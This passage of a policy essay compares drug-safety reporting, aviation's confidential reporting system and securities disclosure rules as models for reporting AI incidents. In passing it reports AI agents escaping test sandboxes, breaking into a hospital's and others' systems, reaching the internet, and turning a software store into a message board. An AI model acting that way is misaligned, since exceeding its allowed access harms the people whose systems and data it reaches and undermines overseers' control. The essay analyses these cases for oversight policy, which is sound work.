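| Regulators outside the EEA | 134 | On request |
| Sponsors of clinical trials | 272 | Only reports they sent in themselves |

The European Medicines Agency lets the public see 11 of the 21 elements about the reaction but only four of the 96 about the patient, and none of the test results or the case narrative. These limits are meant to stop anyone recognising a patient. The Agency also replaces the name of a national regulator with "EEA Regulator", because the name could reveal the country. Public users get guidance on interpreting the data, including advice not to change their medication without consulting a health professional, according to the Agency's *Access to EudraVigilance data*.

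The Agency applies the same limits to data it publishes on its own initiative and data it releases on request, so readers of the policy can predict what they will receive. But the tiers mainly protect privacy. Few of the 219 elements hidden from the public would help anyone cause another case of liver failure, whereas an AI incident report may contain working instructions for another break-in. Disclosure tiers for AI incidents would have to sort facts by how dangerous they are as well as by whom they identify.

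### What a reporting ratio measures

Regulators search databases like EudraVigilance for signals, which are hints of a new risk that deserve investigation. One simple tool is the proportional reporting ratio:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction being studied, and *b* is the number that link it to any other reaction. For all other drugs, *c* is the number of reports of the same reaction, and *d* is the number of reports of any other reaction.

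Suppose the arthritis drug is now on sale and 40 of its 2,000 reports, or 2%, are about liver failure. For other drugs, 2,500 of 500,000 reports, or 0.5%, are about liver failure. The ratio of the two percentages is 4.

A ratio of 4 doesn't mean the drug quadruples the risk of liver failure, because the formula doesn't include the number of people who took it. The ratio would be the same whether the 40 reports came from 10,000 patients or a million. It can also change when the risk stays the same. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to send in 40 old, unreported cases of liver failure, the ratio rises from 4 to about 7.8. If the drug also causes a harmless rash that brings in 2,000 more reports, the ratio falls from 4 to 2. A high ratio is still a reason to examine the cases, but a low one is poor evidence that the drug is safe.

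### The reactions nobody reports

Most reactions never enter these databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In the general-practice studies that compared them, the median was 80% for more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospital studies, it was 95% even for the more serious ones.

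The studies used very different methods, so 94% is a rough figure. Some of the missing reactions were probably too minor or too familiar for busy doctors to report, but life-threatening reactions also go unreported. Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. The same review cites one Australian centre that had reported about 72% of its severe skin reactions, so such low rates are not inevitable. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) note that their 2009 review strongly linked under-reporting to what health professionals knew and believed about it.

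Under-reporting distorts the proportional reporting ratio when doctors miss some kinds of reaction more than others, for example because they recognise one as a drug effect and put another down to age. If they omitted the same share of every kind, all four counts would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay the same. Legal deadlines do not solve under-reporting, because a company's 15 days begin only when it receives a report, so it could meet every deadline while nearly all the reactions to its drug went unreported.

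### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Spontaneous reports are a poor way to detect this kind of harm, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller. But better evidence than spontaneous reports existed early for rofecoxib.

*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* gives the main dates for rofecoxib. European and US regulators approved the drug in 1999. In June 2000, the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial comparing rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. About 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, against 0.1% of the naproxen group. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Warnings about heart attacks and strokes did not appear on the label until April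 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found a higher risk with rofecoxib than with a placebo.

Doctors who relied on the medical literature also had an incomplete count. The journal article on VIGOR, published in November 2000, reported 17 of the 20 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. At least two of its authors had known about the other three for months, and FDA posted the full count online in February 2001. Merck argued that the three came after a cut-off date fixed in advance. In December 2005, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that inaccuracies in the article's data raised concern about some of its conclusions. Including the three cases would have raised the estimated relative risk from 4.25 to 5, a fairly small change. The naproxen explanation and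 the slow label change probably did more damage than the omission.

Merck also had data from other trials. Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 of the company's placebo-controlled trials, with 20,152 participants, and found that rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk was apparent nearly three and a half years before the drug was withdrawn (HealthDay, *Rofecoxib cardiovascular risk apparent in late 2000*).

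Ordinary medical records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risks at about the same time. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, studied 3,218 British rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Comparing each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their earlier use showed a link within two years of the drug's launch. Comparing these patients with other users required three years of data to show it. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and their two methods gave very different estimates of the overall increase in risk, 83% and 18%. The study is therefore better evidence that records could have prompted an earlier investigation than of how large the risk was.

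FDA had the VIGOR results more than four years before Merck withdrew Vioxx, so faster reports to FDA would not have fixed the main problem. The two US reporting rules set deadlines for companies to inform FDA, but no deadline for FDA to warn doctors.

### Applying the drug tests to AI incidents

An expectedness test for AI would need a written baseline of known behaviour. For a released model, this could be its system card, in which the developer describes how the model behaved in testing. But developers write their own system cards, and a sentence such as "agents may occasionally exceed their instructions" could make almost anything count as expected. The drug rules address this by treating an event as expected only if the baseline matches its severity and specific nature. By that standard, such a sentence would not cover an agent that broke into a hospital's server. Unreleased models, like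 the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in, have no public card, so they would need something closer to an investigator brochure, filed before testing begins. The baseline would also need frequent revision, because a new version of a model can behave differently.

The rule about rising rates is easier to apply to AI incidents. If Anthropic had listed Claude's visa application of May 2026 as known behaviour, a rate rule could still have required a report on the 19 applications that followed in August, provided they counted as serious.

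The drug definition of seriousness would miss many control incidents because it mostly counts outcomes that happened. An event is not "life-threatening" merely because a worse version could have killed someone. An agent's escape from its sandbox would meet few of the criteria if it harmed nobody. The provision for events that need treatment to prevent a serious outcome is a better model, since someone must also intervene to stop an escaped agent.

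Pooling cases would be harder at first for AI incidents than for drug reactions. A drug may have thousands of reports in a database, but when OpenAI's agents turned a software store into a message board, there may have been no comparable cases to count. A reporting ratio would be useless for an event like that. But developers have an advantage over drug regulators. They can use logs to trace what an agent did step by step, so they may be able to establish the cause from a single case. If they record every run, they can also calculate how often something happens instead of relying on a ratio of reports.

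Some details from the drug forms would be useful in AI incident reports even with few cases. US reports on approved drugs include whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it returned when they restarted. OpenAI unintentionally ran a similar check in July, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests and agents were back on the internet a day later. The forms also ask for the drug's lot number, which can link patients in different hospitals to one bad batch. If AI incident reports had named the supplier of the test environment, a regulator could have linked the incidents at Irregular's four clients.

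## How aviation protects confidential reports

Flying mistakes that end safely can go unreported, because often only the crew knows that anything went wrong. Since 1976 the United States has encouraged pilots to report such mistakes by promising them confidentiality and, under certain conditions, freedom from penalties.

### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was heading for Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and strong wind. When it was 44 nautical miles out, a controller told the crew they were "cleared for the approach". The pilots took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet straight away, but the controllers believed the pilots were still responsible for avoiding high ground. The plane hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, and all 92 people on board died.

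Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way but landed safely. The crew reported it through an anonymous, no-punishment programme that United had started that January. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), United then contacted the Dulles tower, run by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and came away believing that controllers would handle the approach differently. United also asked several other pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline made no recommendation to the FAA and sent a reminder only to its own crews.

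There was no good way for United's warning to reach other airlines, but the FAA had also failed to act on warnings it already had. It had known about the ambiguous wording for years. TWA wrote to the agency in July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers that December, then cancelled the notice less than six months later. The story is usually told as one of a vital warning that stayed inside one company, as in NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). An older NASA newsletter, *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), does mention that the FAA had been notified. The reporting system that followed was much better at getting warnings to other airlines than at getting the regulator to act on them.

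### From a pilot's form to a public database

The FAA announced a reporting programme in spring 1975. But it recognised that pilots would not trust an agency that could fine them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article by the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA, which researches aviation and cannot punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Reports began arriving in April 1976.

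NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) includes a recent example of what people report. A private pilot flying up the California coast could not reach air traffic control by radio. The pilot descended to pass under the outer ring of Monterey's controlled airspace, turned to follow the shoreline and strayed half a mile into the core for about a minute. The report attributed the incursion to the pilot's loss of awareness, but also said radio reception south of Carmel had been poor for years and suggested where to put a new transceiver.

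Confidential reports reach NASA online or by post. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA bars analysts from continuing employment with the FAA or an airline. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller analysis. They may phone the reporter to clarify a detail, which an anonymous system would not allow.

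The reporter's name is on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as proof of filing and keeps no copy. Analysts remove anything else that could identify the reporter, and NASA (2021) says they also remove details that could identify companies. Once the record is in the public database, NASA destroys the original report.

If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA sends a de-identified alert to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. It sends "For Your Information" notices about less urgent matters and discusses selected cases with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference. In June 2026, NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, or about one for every 340 reports. By April 2026, its totals were more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts.

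### What the waiver covers

Reporters have two protections, both set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also known as Advisory Circular 00-46F. One concerns evidence. Under section 91.25 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, the FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to take action against someone. The other concerns penalties. The FAA might learn about the Monterey flight from radar, for instance, and find that the pilot broke the rules. It will still impose no fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

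- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. A finding of violation counts against the pilot for five years even when it carries no penalty, so a pilot cannot use the waiver repeatedly.

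The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) does not keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the names still attached. NASA (2017) states in a presentation that the system is not meant for whistleblowing, accountability or enforcement.

### Required notice and just culture

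Other channels handle accidents and the more serious incidents. The US rule is in the eCFR's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* (1988), and the EU rule is Regulation 376/2014.

| | ASRS | US accident notice | EU Regulation 376/2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Anyone, voluntarily | The aircraft's operator, by law | Pilots, engineers, controllers and other listed staff, then their organisations, by law; anyone else voluntarily |
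| What they report | Hazards, mistakes and near misses | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Events that may pose a significant safety risk |
| Time allowed | No limit, but ten days for the waiver | Immediately, with a written report within ten days of an accident | 72 hours for the individual, and 72 hours for the organisation once it knows |
| First recipient | NASA | Nearest NTSB office | Usually the employer, which tells the national authority or the EU aviation agency |
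| What the public sees | Selected reports without names | Investigation reports that name the airline | At least a yearly national review without names |

The American duty to notify covers deaths, serious injuries, substantial damage and a list of specific failures, such as a fire in flight, so near misses can fall outside it. In December 2022, a United jet that had just left Maui dived towards the Pacific before its crew recovered. Nothing on the list obviously covers such a dive. The crew filed internal safety reports and received more training, and the public heard about the dive only when The Air Current, an aviation news site, wrote about it two months later.

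The EU combines compulsory reporting with "just culture", the principle that staff should not suffer for actions or decisions that fit their training and experience. Gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. If the authorities learn of an unintentional breach only through a report, they should not bring proceedings over it unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Injured people can still sue. Someone who deliberately fails to file a compulsory report can lose protection and face a penalty.

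The EU also requires an organisation that identifies a risk from a report to send the authorities any preliminary analysis and its planned action within 30 days of the report. The organisation must normally send its final results within three months.

### Four premises of a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that a report made under stated conditions will not be used to punish the reporter. The argument for one assumes that people close to the work know things others don't, that fear of punishment keeps them quiet, that protection gets them to report, and that their reports lead to repairs.

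The people involved in an incident can know things that no one else would learn. The United crew's early descent in 1974 ended in an ordinary landing, so nobody else had much reason to investigate it. Machines now record most of what happens in a flight, but a record that a plane went down to 1,800 feet may not explain why its captain thought that was allowed. People who file reports can be mistaken, though, and NASA does not verify what they write.

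Witnesses at the NTSB's hearing on Flight 514 supported the second premise. They testified that people hadn't told the FAA and the airlines about unsafe conditions for fear of punishment, and they asked for a system with immunity. Pilots and controllers had a reason to say this, since they stood to gain from immunity. Fear is also only one cause of silence, because some people are busy, don't recognise a hazard, or doubt that anyone will fix it. Doctors fail to report most drug reactions, even though few such reports would expose them to punishment.

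A safe harbour probably removes one barrier to reporting, but it doesn't guarantee that people will keep reporting. United's programme produced its crucial report within ten months. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and nearly 12,000 in June 2026, but nobody can say how much of the increase is due to the waiver, because flying has grown enormously since the 1970s, online forms have made reporting easier, and airlines can now forward reports from their own systems. Reports to protected programmes can also fall. The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) shows reports from US Air Force transport crews on course for 543 in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 688 the year before.

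The fourth premise is the weakest. Some alerts have led to repairs. After ASRS alerts in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a pavement marking that pilots could miss in bad weather, and the FAA agreed to correct a chart that gave the wrong direction for a holding pattern. NASA also credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. But NASA selected these examples, has no power to order changes, and does not say what share of its alerts led to one.

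Protecting confidential reports does not ensure that anyone acts on them. In a 2026 report, a controller described light aircraft crossing the path of jets approaching Teterboro, New Jersey, without having to contact the tower. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. The FAA's handling of TWA's letter in 1970 had the same weakness. A safe harbour therefore needs a separate duty to respond to reports, as in the EU, which sets 30-day and three-month deadlines.

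### Why reports do not give rates

Like the drug databases, even a very large collection of voluntary aviation reports cannot show how often something happens. Suppose pilots line up with the wrong runway 1,000 times in a year and report 10% of the cases, producing 100 reports. The next year, better lighting halves the mistakes to 500, but a publicity campaign raises the reporting rate to 30%. Pilots then file 150 reports, 50% more than the year before, even though they made half as many mistakes.

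Real figures are just as hard to interpret. ASRS reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) could not determine whether members were flying more safely or had become less likely to report problems.

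Voluntary reports can reveal that a hazard exists and how people get into trouble with it. Estimating how often it occurs requires other data, such as compulsory reports or automatic flight data together with a count of flights. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. It recommends that AI incident reporting combine compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public.

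### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can report a hazard only if they can recognise it. Boeing had withheld from 737 MAX pilots the fact that the plane had software, called MCAS, that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In the original design, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. This happened in crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

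Boeing originally meant MCAS to operate only at high speed, but extended it to low speeds during development. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The group left MCAS out of its report, and the manuals and training materials of US airlines left it out too. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA, the one judging whether the plane was airworthy, about the change. So the FAA as an institution had the information, but the officials deciding on training did not. (In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.)

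According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, Boeing also did not tell the FAA or its customers about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic.

In a near miss the day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same failure in the same plane and survived by switching off the motor that MCAS was using to push the nose down. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's log entry didn't mention switching off the motor, or the stall warning that had shaken the control column for much of the flight. As a result, the next crew had much less warning than they could have had.

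After that first crash, Boeing told airlines about MCAS, and American pilots began complaining to ASRS. In November 2018, four months before the second crash, one captain filed a report calling the flight manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The FAA knew the plane was dangerous from its own analysis, which estimated in December 2018 that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

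Pilots could not describe a system they had never heard of, so better protection for them would not have solved this. The waiver is for people who want to admit an honest mistake, whereas Boeing concealed MCAS deliberately. Boeing engineers could have written to NASA, but accusing their employer is outside the purpose of ASRS. A firm duty to tell both the training officials and the pilots about any change to software that can move the controls would have been more useful.

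### What would carry over to AI

AI developers still need human reporters, even though they already record far more than an aircraft does, because an agent's logs don't show who read an alert or what that person decided to do. Some OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and a confidential channel could have brought that knowledge to someone outside their team in time.

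De-identification would be much harder for AI incidents, though. Thousands of pilots could plausibly have written a given ASRS report, but only a few companies train frontier models. Anyone who had followed the news in 2026 would recognise OpenAI in an account of agents that turned a software store into a message board, even with the names removed. Inside the company, the details might identify one small team. The EU regulation calls information "disidentified" once personal data has been removed. Anonymisation also removes the organisation's name and any clue from which a reader could infer it. Fully anonymising an AI incident report might also remove the details others need to learn from it.

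One way around this would be to publish a description of the hazard but not of the incident. For example, a notice could advise developers to check whether their agents can write to a shared software store. This would identify nobody and give other safety teams most of what they need. The body running the reporting system could keep the full account for its own analysis and publish more of it later, once several companies have reported similar problems. This would work less well for strange, one-off behaviour, because other teams would need to know the sequence of events to learn from it.

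The FAA's waiver also fits individuals better than companies. A pilot who reports a bad approach may have to fly it again next week, so the pilot benefits from getting it fixed, but a developer may lose more by disclosing an incident than by having it happen again. A company running millions of agent sessions could also easily lose its five-year clean record through one violation. The waiver would then give it no reason to report the next one.

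Companies have a separate arrangement under the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). The FAA forgoes civil penalties if an airline or manufacturer identifies, reports and corrects its own apparent violation. This is a better model for AI developers than ASRS because they would have to correct the problem to earn protection. It is also a useful standard for judging US moves to limit liability for AI incident reports, which, without a similar condition, could reward a company merely for filing first.

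Any such protection would need exclusions as firm as the FAA's. A safe harbour should cover an agent's escape that hurt nobody. The Hugging Face break-in, which reached other people's private data, is closer to an accident and belongs in a compulsory channel. If the waiver required a report within ten days, OpenAI would have lost it by delaying in telling Services Australia about the Medicare portal. Victims would also have to be told what happened, because they need the facts to repair their systems, whereas hiding a pilot's name from the public does little harm to passengers.

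It is less clear who would play NASA's part in AI. ASRS can draw on retired pilots and controllers who know the work and no longer depend on an airline. Frontier AI is so new that it has few retired experts, and many people who could understand a report work for AI companies, hope to, or rely on them for access to models. Wei and Heim note that the FAA maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, so AI reporting might not need a single body that everyone trusts. A channel for developers' staff could begin with a small group of analysts who, like those at ASRS, are not allowed to work for the regulator or for any company whose reports they read.

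## How securities law decides what investors must be told

Drug companies and airlines must report certain events to a regulator unprompted, but US securities law often lets companies that sell shares to the public withhold facts, even ones investors would like to know. However, a company that tells some investors must usually tell all of them, because those who hear first can profit by trading with those who don't yet know. For example, if the finance chief of a listed AI developer mentions to one fund manager that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems, the fund can sell its shares that morning to buyers who would have paid less had they known.

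### What counts as material

Most of these rules apply only to material facts. The Supreme Court set the test in TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), a dispute over what a company should have told shareholders before they voted on a deal. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also said there must be a substantial likelihood that the fact would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court thought that standard was too low, partly because companies afraid of being sued would bury their shareholders in trivia.

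In Basic v. Levinson (1988), the Supreme Court applied the test to people buying and selling shares, and to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who sold after the denials missed the higher price paid in the merger. The company argued that talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that fixed rule and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company.

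The Court rejected another fixed threshold for materiality in Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011), which concerned reports that users of a cold remedy had lost their sense of smell. The manufacturer argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court held unanimously that such reports could still matter to investors. By the same reasoning, a developer could not dismiss an agent's escape as immaterial just because it had happened once.

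### Probability times magnitude

Take an invented developer worth $200 billion, with annual profits of $10 billion. One of its agents has left a test environment and copied a customer's records. The break-in is certain, but its cost is not, and managers estimate three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator forces the main model off the market for three months | 5% | $12 billion | $600 million |
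| The customer leaves and sues | 30% | $400 million | $120 million |
| Only repairs and legal fees | 65% | $20 million | $13 million |
| Total | 100% | | $733 million |

The expected cost looks trivial as a share of the company's market value (0.37%) but not as a share of its annual profit (7.3%). Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first check on whether an error in the accounts is material, although staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone. The Court in Basic did not set a threshold or say what to compare the expected cost with.

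Profit can also be a poor benchmark. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Five per cent of the second-quarter profit is about $49 million, but the same calculation gives no meaningful figure for a quarter with a loss.

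The result depends mostly on the 5% chance of a forced withdrawal, which is little better than a guess. If managers put it at 1% and move the other four percentage points to the cheapest outcome, the expected cost falls to about $254 million, or 2.5% of profit. Managers who would rather stay silent can therefore easily adjust this number. An average can also hide what investors care about most, since some would want to know about a 5% chance of losing $12 billion however small the expected cost.

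The sum doesn't include what investors can learn from the escape about future incidents. If the agent got out because nobody was reading the alerts, investors may need to raise their estimates for every future incident. The escape could then be material even if the customer immediately forgave the company.

### Four business days

Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deeming it material, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents*. They do this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact. A company that discovers a data theft on a Monday and finds it material on the Wednesday of the following week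 has until the Tuesday after that to file, 15 days after discovery.

The SEC (2023) starts the clock when a company determines that an incident is material, because companies usually cannot tell this on the day of discovery. If the clock started at discovery, companies would have to file on many trivial intrusions and guess about the serious ones. But a company can then delay its own deadline by taking longer over its assessment, as the sponsor of a drug trial can. The rule therefore requires the company to assess materiality "without unreasonable delay". A company could break this requirement by putting off a board committee's meeting beyond the time it would normally take to convene.

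The company may leave out technical details that would impede its response. It may postpone the whole filing only if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last up to 30 days and be extended by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, a national security risk can justify a final extension of 60 days. AT&T received such delays in 2024 after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft on 19 April and disclosed it on 12 July, 84 days later.

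Item 1.05 is poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents. It defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. If a listed developer's agent breaks into a hospital chain, the clearest damage is to the hospital chain's systems. The hospital chain, if listed, would have to assess whether the break-in was material, but the developer could argue that the rule did not apply to its own part. OpenAI's agents did jeopardise the company's own systems when they took over its software store, but OpenAI was not listed and so had no duty to file.

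The rule was still in force in mid-September 2026, when the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) described the four-day requirement. Companies were also filing under it. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, cites a filing that River Financial Corp made on 25 June 2026 and later amended three times.

But its future is uncertain. A commentary on LexBlog cites the appointment of Paul Atkins as SEC chair in April 2025, the new Republican-appointed majority and continuing efforts to rescind the cyber rules. On 10 April 2026, five banking and securities trade associations asked the SEC to scrap Item 1.05, according to *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026). In their letter, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), the associations argue that periodic reports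 and Item 8.01, a general heading for other events, are adequate. But Item 8.01 is voluntary, and a periodic report can come months after an incident. Without Item 1.05, companies could more often choose when to tell investors about a break-in, so the associations are in effect asking for more selective disclosure.

### What studies of cyber disclosures find

Companies already often use the voluntary heading, Item 8.01. ComplianceHub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* counts 80 cyber-incident filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, only 26 of them under Item 1.05. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also finds that companies increasingly report non-material incidents under Item 8.01. These counts exclude incidents that companies did not disclose.

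Amir, Levi and Livne tried to estimate that hidden part in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018). They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, against 0.7% for disclosed attacks. From these reactions, they estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened. They concluded that companies tend to withhold the more severe attacks.

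That reading is plausible, but part of the larger fall may be a penalty for concealment rather than a response to the attack itself. Outsiders are also more likely to discover severe attacks, and attacks that nobody discovered are missing from the data. The study predates Item 1.05, so it shows how companies behaved when they had more discretion over timing.

Keeping an incident secret within a company doesn't stop people from trading on it. In *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches* (2019), Mitts and Talley compared breached companies with similar unaffected ones before each breach became public. They found unusual activity in the breached companies' put options, which gain value when a share price falls. Somebody apparently knew early, but the trading pattern doesn't show whether it was an employee, a supplier or the hackers.

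Equifax's 2017 data breach is a clearer example of how employees can work out a secret. The credit-reporting company told some employees helping with the response that they were working for an unnamed client. Jun Ying, a senior technology manager, worked out that the victim was Equifax and sold almost $1 million of shares before the company announced the breach. He later went to prison for insider trading. Staff at an AI developer could make the same kind of inference from a cancelled test or a model that suddenly becomes unavailable.

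### Telling one investor means telling all

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, deals with companies that pass news to favoured investors. If a listed company or its senior officials intentionally give material, non-public information to securities professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish promptly after a senior official learns of it, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading on the New York Stock Exchange, whichever is later.

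The rule exempts people who owe the company a duty of confidence, such as its lawyers, and anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. A developer could therefore tell a large shareholder about an unrepaired flaw if the shareholder signed a confidentiality agreement. If the shareholder then sold shares because of what it learned, it could face an insider-trading case.

Regulation FD gives companies little reason to withhold news of an incident from its victims. It covers disclosures to the securities market, not ordinary communications with a government agency, a supplier or the owner of a damaged system. Even if OpenAI had been listed, emailing Services Australia about the Medicare portal would not have obliged it to tell the public at the same time.

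Sharing incidents with other developers is more complicated because they may also be shareholders. Google competes with Anthropic and has invested billions of dollars in it. A warning from Anthropic's engineers to Google's about a faulty test environment would rarely be material. If it were, the obvious precaution would be for Google to promise expressly to keep it confidential. An agreement that only limits how Google may use the information might not be enough.

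### Silence and half-truths

The main US anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false statements of material fact and half-truths, which are accurate statements that mislead because of what they leave out. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether a company also breaks the part of the rule about misleading statements by a "pure omission", which means saying nothing on a subject.

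Macquarie owned a business that stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that new international shipping rules were about to make much less useful. It did not discuss those rules with investors. When it announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price dropped by about 41%. An investor argued that a separate SEC rule had required Macquarie to discuss the trend. The Supreme Court held unanimously that breaking such a duty is not enough for a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), because the omission must also make something the company did say misleading. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out what its rules require, and employees can alert it under securities whistleblower rules.

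The ruling gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. A developer that has never discussed its test environments is safer from investors' lawsuits than one that publishes a post about how well it contains its agents but doesn't mention that one escaped last month.

Risk warnings are a common source of half-truths. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, to outside app developers. Google fixed the flaw and had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, but an internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because warning that something *could* happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled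 for $350 million.

### The European duty to publish

In the European Union, a listed company must publish as soon as possible any price-sensitive "inside information" that directly concerns it. Article 17 of the Market Abuse Regulation lets the company delay on its own responsibility if immediate disclosure is likely to harm its legitimate interests, it can keep the information confidential, and the information does not contradict its latest public communication on the same matter. The third condition has applied since June 2026. Before then, the requirement was that the delay was not likely to mislead the public.

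Suppose an agent has escaped through a flaw that the company needs a week to repair. The company might have a legitimate interest in waiting, but not if it had just announced that its agents could not reach the internet. If a sufficiently accurate rumour spreads, the company must publish as soon as possible, even if the repair isn't finished. Afterwards, it must tell the market regulator that it delayed and explain why, although some countries require the explanation only on request.

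Article 17 is closer to tiered disclosure than the American approach, because it fixes in advance both the duty to publish and the conditions for waiting. But the company decides whether it meets those conditions, whereas in the United States the Attorney General decides whether public safety justifies delaying an Item 1.05 filing. Article 17 applies to companies that have sought or approved trading of their securities in the EU, so it would not cover a developer listed only on New York's Nasdaq exchange.

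### Anthropic's registration statement

A company must register its shares with the SEC before selling them to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy or adequacy. SEC staff received a confidential version in June, four months before the public saw the document.

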